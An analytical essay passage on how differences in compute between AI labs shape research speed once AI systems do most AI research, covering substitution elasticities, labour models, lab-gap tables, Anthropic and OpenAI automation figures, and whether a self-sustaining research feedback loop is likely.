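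If doubling compute alone makes research 1.4 times as fast, the elasticity of research speed to compute is about 0.5. If doubling both compute and staff makes it 1.7 times as fast, λ is about 0.77, and the speed falls short of doubling because some work is duplicated. Comparing these two speed-ups with the speed-up from doubling staff alone gives σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff. The speed-ups from doubling each alone should multiply to less than the speed-up from doubling both if compute and staff are complements, and to more if they are substitutes.

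Asking managers about doublings would be a poor way to measure σ, though. With equal weights on compute and staff and no duplication, doubling compute alone gives a speed-up of 1.40 if σ is 0.83 and 1.47 if σ is 2.58, a difference too small for managers to judge. Asking about ten times the compute would separate the two cases better, since the speed-ups would be 2.8 and 4.6, but managers have less experience of changes that large.

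Experiments would avoid relying on managers' judgement. Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs give teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute and compare their progress. Because human staff are expensive, they suggest that labs could vary the amount of AI labour instead. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, and testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. They warn that only an organisation able to pay for a frontier training run could test methods at frontier scale.

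Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned to run randomised trials to estimate σ. Thirteen months later, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such experiments as data they would like to have. The only evidence they cited on how easily staff can replace compute was Whitfill and Wu's 2025 paper.

Whether a trial could work would depend largely on how much it changed teams' compute. If the elasticity is 0.5 and differences unrelated to compute leave about two thirds of teams within a factor of two of the typical team's speed, a lab would need about 63 teams with doubled compute and 63 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With a tenfold difference, six or seven teams in each group would be enough, but few labs would willingly cut half of their teams to a tenth of the others' compute for months.

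The trial would also need a measure of progress that is comparable across teams, such as the compute factor of the changes each team gets into the next model. The teams would have to keep their results to themselves until the end. If a team with little compute can read what a team with plenty has found, the difference between them shrinks, as it does between labs.

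## What changes when AI systems do the research

The comparisons and estimates so far mostly describe labs where people do the research. A lab with few chips can partly make up for the shortage by hiring able people, because the number and skill of its staff don't depend on its chips. AI systems that do research need chips to run, so once they do most of the work, a lab with a tenth of another lab's compute can run a tenth as many experiments and also has about a tenth as many researchers.

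### Researchers that run on chips

Whitfill and Wu, whose estimates of how well staff can replace compute were inconclusive, also modelled what happens after somebody builds an AI system that can replace a human researcher. In simplified notation, a lab's research labour becomes

labour = H + A · I / c

H is the number of human researchers, and I is the compute the lab uses to run AI researchers (its inference compute). With the lab's starting methods, c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher as good as a human one, and A is the factor by which those methods have become more efficient since. A lab that doubles A can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. This assumes that better methods reduce the compute needed to run models as well as to train them, which is roughly true of some methods and not of others.

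One informal estimate is that a fivefold cut in a lab's compute would slow human-led research about 2-fold and automated research about 3.5-fold. The first figure assumes that research speed rises with the square root of experimental compute, which gives a slowdown of about 2.2-fold, rounded to 2. In automated research, the same cut also removes four fifths of the AI researchers. Losing researchers hurts less than slowing them all down, because parallel work overlaps, so the number of researchers gets an exponent of only 0.25. The slowdown is then 5^(0.5 + 0.25), or 3.3-fold. This is rounded up to 3.5 because experiments may matter more when labour is plentiful, and because a lab short of chips may also have to run slower AI researchers.

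If a fivefold cut in compute slows research 3.5-fold, the elasticity of research speed to compute is about 0.78. A lab with ten times as much compute as another would do research about 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5) when people do the research, and about 6 times as fast (10^0.78) when AI systems do. These exponents are guesses, informed by the same small polls as the AI 2027 forecast.

Labs will move from one case to the other gradually. The table follows two labs that use the same methods and have 1,000 human researchers each. Lab A has ten times as much compute as Lab B and runs ten times as many AI researchers. The last column uses exponents of 0.5 for experimental compute and 0.25 for labour, without the rounding.

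| AI researchers at Lab A | AI researchers at Lab B | Gap in total labour | Gap in research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.1× | 3.2× |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.8× | 3.7× |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5.5× | 4.8× |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 9.2× | 5.5× |

Lab B's human staff limit how far it falls behind Lab A until the AI researchers at Lab A outnumber the people there several times over. Today's labs are at the top of the table or above it, so comparisons between them probably understate how much compute will matter later.

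In the earlier example of two labs that never learn from each other, the richer lab was 23 times as efficient as the other after two years. At an elasticity of 0.78, it would be about 47 times as efficient. That calculation still leaves out the A in the labour formula. The lab with better methods can run more AI researchers on each chip, and those researchers find further improvements.

In Jones's model with β at 0.5, the gap between the two labs stopped widening at tenfold when people did the research. If AI systems do all of it, with the exponents in the table, the gap reaches about 27-fold after two years and 400-fold after five, and stops widening only at about 1,000-fold. With β at 1, the gap stops widening at tenfold if AI systems do the research, compared with 3.2-fold if people do. If AI systems do the research and β is below 0.25, the gap never stops widening. These figures aren't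 forecasts, since no real lab is isolated from its rivals for five years, but they show that less limits a leading lab's advantage when AI systems do the research.

Automation could help labs that have little compute but are even shorter of staff. DeepSeek may be one, since it had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. If so, having AI systems do the research would narrow the gap in labour, even while the gap in experiments stayed the same. The gap in researchers may be smaller than twentyfold, because staff counts include salespeople and lawyers.

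A lab with less compute may also have less capable AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues treat the effective number of AI researchers as inference compute multiplied by a quality factor. Using work by Villalobos and Atkinson on trading training compute for inference compute, they estimate that this factor grows by about 16 to 35% with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Any lab can run the best open-weight model, which limits how far behind its AI researchers can be, but in early 2026 the best open models were about 8 points behind the best closed ones. By this formula, a lab that relied on open models would need 3 to 11 times as much inference compute to get the same research labour as a lab using the best closed models. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the underlying estimates are out of date and come from studies with different tasks, so the size of the disadvantage is very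 uncertain.

### If experiments set the pace

Epoch AI researchers have argued that AI research needs experiments however many researchers there are, so a large number of AI systems doing research would soon be waiting for chips. They cite an estimate by Oberfield and Raval (2014) that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. They think a similar value in AI research would stop a runaway acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson quotes and responds to their argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*.

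Davidson reconstructs the argument with the formula that Whitfill and Wu also use. If σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, research speed approaches a ceiling as labour grows without limit:

highest speed-up = γ^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ is the weight on compute, which Davidson sets to 0.5. The second column of the table gives the ceiling. The third applies the same formula to two labs with equal human staff, one of which has ten times as much compute, and takes the poorer lab's compute and staff to be in balance.

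| σ | Highest speed-up from unlimited AI researchers, chips fixed | Gap in research speed, equal human staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.8× |
| 0.71 | 6× | 2.4× |
| 0.83 | 32× | 2.8× |
| 0.87 | about 100× | 2.9× |
| 1 | no limit | 3.2× |

A compute lead can matter more when AI systems do the research, even if a low ceiling means that automation speeds up research less than many people expect. Each lab's ceiling is proportional to its experimental compute, so if both labs in the table had unlimited AI researchers, the one with ten times the compute would be ten times as fast in every row with a ceiling. Its advantage would grow from between 1.8-fold and 2.9-fold to tenfold, because extra researchers would add nothing at either lab and the lab with less compute could no longer use them to partly make up the difference.

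The same happens without a ceiling, as long as each lab's number of AI researchers is proportional to its chips. A lab with ten times as much of every input gets ten times the research effort, whatever σ is. Only duplicated work reduces the gap in speed, and an exponent of 0.78 on total effort brings it back to sixfold. The dispute over σ matters for predicting how fast the whole field will move after automation, but much less for predicting the gap between two labs.

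If near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck, that would favour the poorer lab, because a richer lab that also trains larger models may not be able to run any more of them than the poorer lab. Davidson objects, as he did to Josephson, that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though such experiments have become scarcer. This objection is fair but not decisive, because research staff and total research compute grew quickly over the same years and could have hidden a slowdown.

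Davidson also questions how reliable the formula is. Economists typically estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but automated research could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks. Davidson cites Jones's hypothesis that firms need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs, and adds that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

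His strongest point is that the factory estimates measure only the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Hiring a thousand more similar people may not improve the choice of experiments, while a much better researcher might avoid most failed experiments. He also argues that the ceilings are implausibly low. A sixfold limit would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't make progress seven times as fast as today, and he thinks they could at least redesign experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every part of the software. This rests mostly on his own judgement and his conversations with AI researchers.

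*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* reaches a similar view. It describes a hypothetical company with the same compute as a normal lab but a fifth of the staff, all working 50 times more slowly. Anyone who expects that company to make much less progress should also expect a lab with many fast AI researchers to make much more, unless something makes today's balance of staff and compute special. But labs chose that balance, and they may already have enough people to use their chips well. In that case, losing researchers could slow progress even if adding more would not speed it up.

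Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, despite the limits on compute. In his account, bottlenecks would not slow progress much until AI labour had grown to many thousands of times the human contribution. That would leave a long period in which a richer lab could turn extra inference compute into faster research.

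### Better judgement as a substitute for chips

If good judgement lets a lab get the same result from half as many experiments, this has the same effect as doubling its experimental compute. A lab with little compute and excellent judgement could in principle match one with much more compute. But in automated research the judgement would also come from a model, and the labs with the most compute usually have the best models.

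People still supply most of the judgment about what to try next in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session ended, then judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's. It preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. But Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had done badly. In 127 cases where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

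Going by these results, able staff give a lab with few chips an advantage that rivals can't yet get from more compute. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months suggests that this advantage may not last, although the judge was itself a Claude model and the test covered single steps, not the choice of what to work on.

AI systems are much further ahead at work with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code is and doesn't carry over to real training. In another project, Claude agents worked on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human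 researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

At about $22 of compute per agent-hour, any lab in the spending records could afford such a project. A tenth of MiniMax's yearly R&D compute budget would pay for about 310 agents working 2,000 hours each, and a tenth of OpenAI's projected 2025 budget would pay for 20,000 such agents. So labs with little compute can still benefit from automation, which could make a small lab's staff several times more productive on problems with cheap, checkable experiments. But agents can find methods whose gains grow with scale only if the lab can afford experiments large enough to show a trend.

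### Following a faster leader

Labs with little compute could stay near the frontier even when their own research is six times slower, if they can keep copying as they do now. But the same delay in copying leaves them further behind when the leader moves faster. If the leader's efficiency improves tenfold a year, a lab that gets every method six months late is 3.2-fold behind. If automation doubled the leader's speed, to 100-fold a year, the same delay would leave the lab tenfold behind. At triple the original speed, it would be 32-fold behind.

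AI systems may also shorten the delay. CORE-Bench, a test Anthropic cites, measures whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. A lab with few researchers can therefore check far more published work than it used to. This helps only with published methods, and reproducing a result from the original code is much easier than working out a method from a rival's product.

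Leading labs can also use their best models before anyone else can. Anthropic's charts of its own engineering work list Mythos Preview twice, first with internal access only and again after its release. Before a model is released, the lab's own researchers can use it, but rivals can't rent it or train on its outputs. The longer a lab keeps a model internal, the less its rivals can narrow the gap through distillation.

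Anthropic also treats information about its research as something that would help competitors. METR, an outside evaluator, had a high level of access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions suggest that Anthropic believes some of what it knows about automating research hasn't spread yet, though that knowledge could still spread when researchers change jobs or rivals study a released model.

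### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where a system works without people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of the work was at AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where Claude at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

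IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 development tasks from its internal work logs, Slack messages and documents for July 2026 and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Anthropic's own models could misjudge how much a person contributed when the records describe the work only briefly. The rise from 1% to 26% is too large to be only a rating error, but the exact level deserves little weight.

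In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They don't count as 30,000 researchers in the labour formula, because people still set their goals and check their work.

Cunningham and colleagues report that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have been 1% or less at the start of the year. OpenAI gave only the growth, so the share in July could have been anything up to 100%. Still, running AI systems was evidently a negligible use of research compute until 2026. All the comparisons between labs in 2025 and earlier predate that change.

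With the exponents used earlier, a lab that relied wholly on AI researchers would do best to use a third of its research compute to run them and two thirds for experiments. If labs are moving towards something like that split, they will need research compute for both researchers and experiments, which will worsen the shortage at labs that have little of it.

### How much faster research has become

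Measures of activity have grown much more than estimates of research speed. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

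Research as a whole had sped up less than that. According to Anthropic's August risk report, as covered in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), AI assistance had made the company's research significantly faster, but Anthropic didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

These figures fit together if labour is only one input to research. With an exponent on labour between 0.25 and 0.5, four times as much labour makes research 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The index implies a similar speedup. If its shares reflect time spent, and the 26% of work that Claude led took no time while the rest went at its old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has also found that human code review has become a new bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts, because the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how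 much faster the whole can get.

Ben Todd, writing from outside the company, reaches much the same view in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He judges that AI tools help researchers get visibly more done, but that the gain is probably too small to speed up progress much. He also sees signs that compute prices may be rising, as they would if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. Higher prices would make it more expensive for labs that rent their compute, including most smaller ones, to use AI systems as researchers.

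Anthropic's 2026 gains were therefore real but modest compared with the sixfold difference that full automation might make between a rich lab and a poor one. So far, they have added little to the advantage Anthropic gets from being richer. 2026 probably still belongs in the upper rows of the table of two labs.

### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

The gap between labs would behave quite differently if AI research began to accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. Better methods produce a more capable model, the model adds to the lab's research effort, and the extra effort produces better methods. Progress speeds up by itself only if each round of the loop returns more than the last one put in:

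return to research × extra effort per point of capability × points gained per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the return to research to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort each grew about threefold a year. They set the last term to 6.5, meaning that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency (one unit on a natural log scale) raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 6.5 points. The middle term must then be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point must raise research effort by at least about 15%.

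To estimate the actual value, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when AI gave engineers no clear speed-up, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They used Anthropic's figure of a fourfold speed-up for the later model, although they think it is very likely too high. That works out to about 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop requires.

Even a feedback loop this weak would add to a lab's lead. At 9% per point, each round of improvement produces a gain about 56% as large as the one before, so a lab that permanently raised its research effort by 10% would eventually have methods about 24% better instead of 10%. A lab with more compute would get that extra gain across all its compute, as long as its rivals didn't copy the methods. If each round produced a larger gain than the one before, the lab's lead over a rival that couldn't copy its methods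 would keep growing.

Whether 9% is below the threshold depends on inputs that the rest of the evidence doesn't settle. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. But if AI has less than doubled Anthropic's research speed, as the company says, the estimate falls to about 4% per point, below both that threshold and the original one. Cunningham and colleagues add that the gain per point is probably rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The gain for the latest points could therefore be much higher than the average over all 16.

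In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. The September paper also lists reasons why acceleration might not last. For example, improvements might need larger training runs to be useful, or AI systems might speed up only the parts of the work that are easy to check, until the other parts limit overall progress. A shortage of training compute would affect labs with little of it first.

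The 2026 figures on automated research come from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the labs with the most compute, so they don't show whether labs with less compute are falling behind in automation. Testing that would require DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot to publish the same measures: the share of research that AI systems lead, the number of agents running and, most importantly, the share of research compute used to run them. If a lab with a tenth of the compute reported about a tenth as many agents per human researcher, and slower efficiency gains than before, that would be the first direct sign that chips had begun to limit how many AI researchers a lab can run as well as how many experiments.
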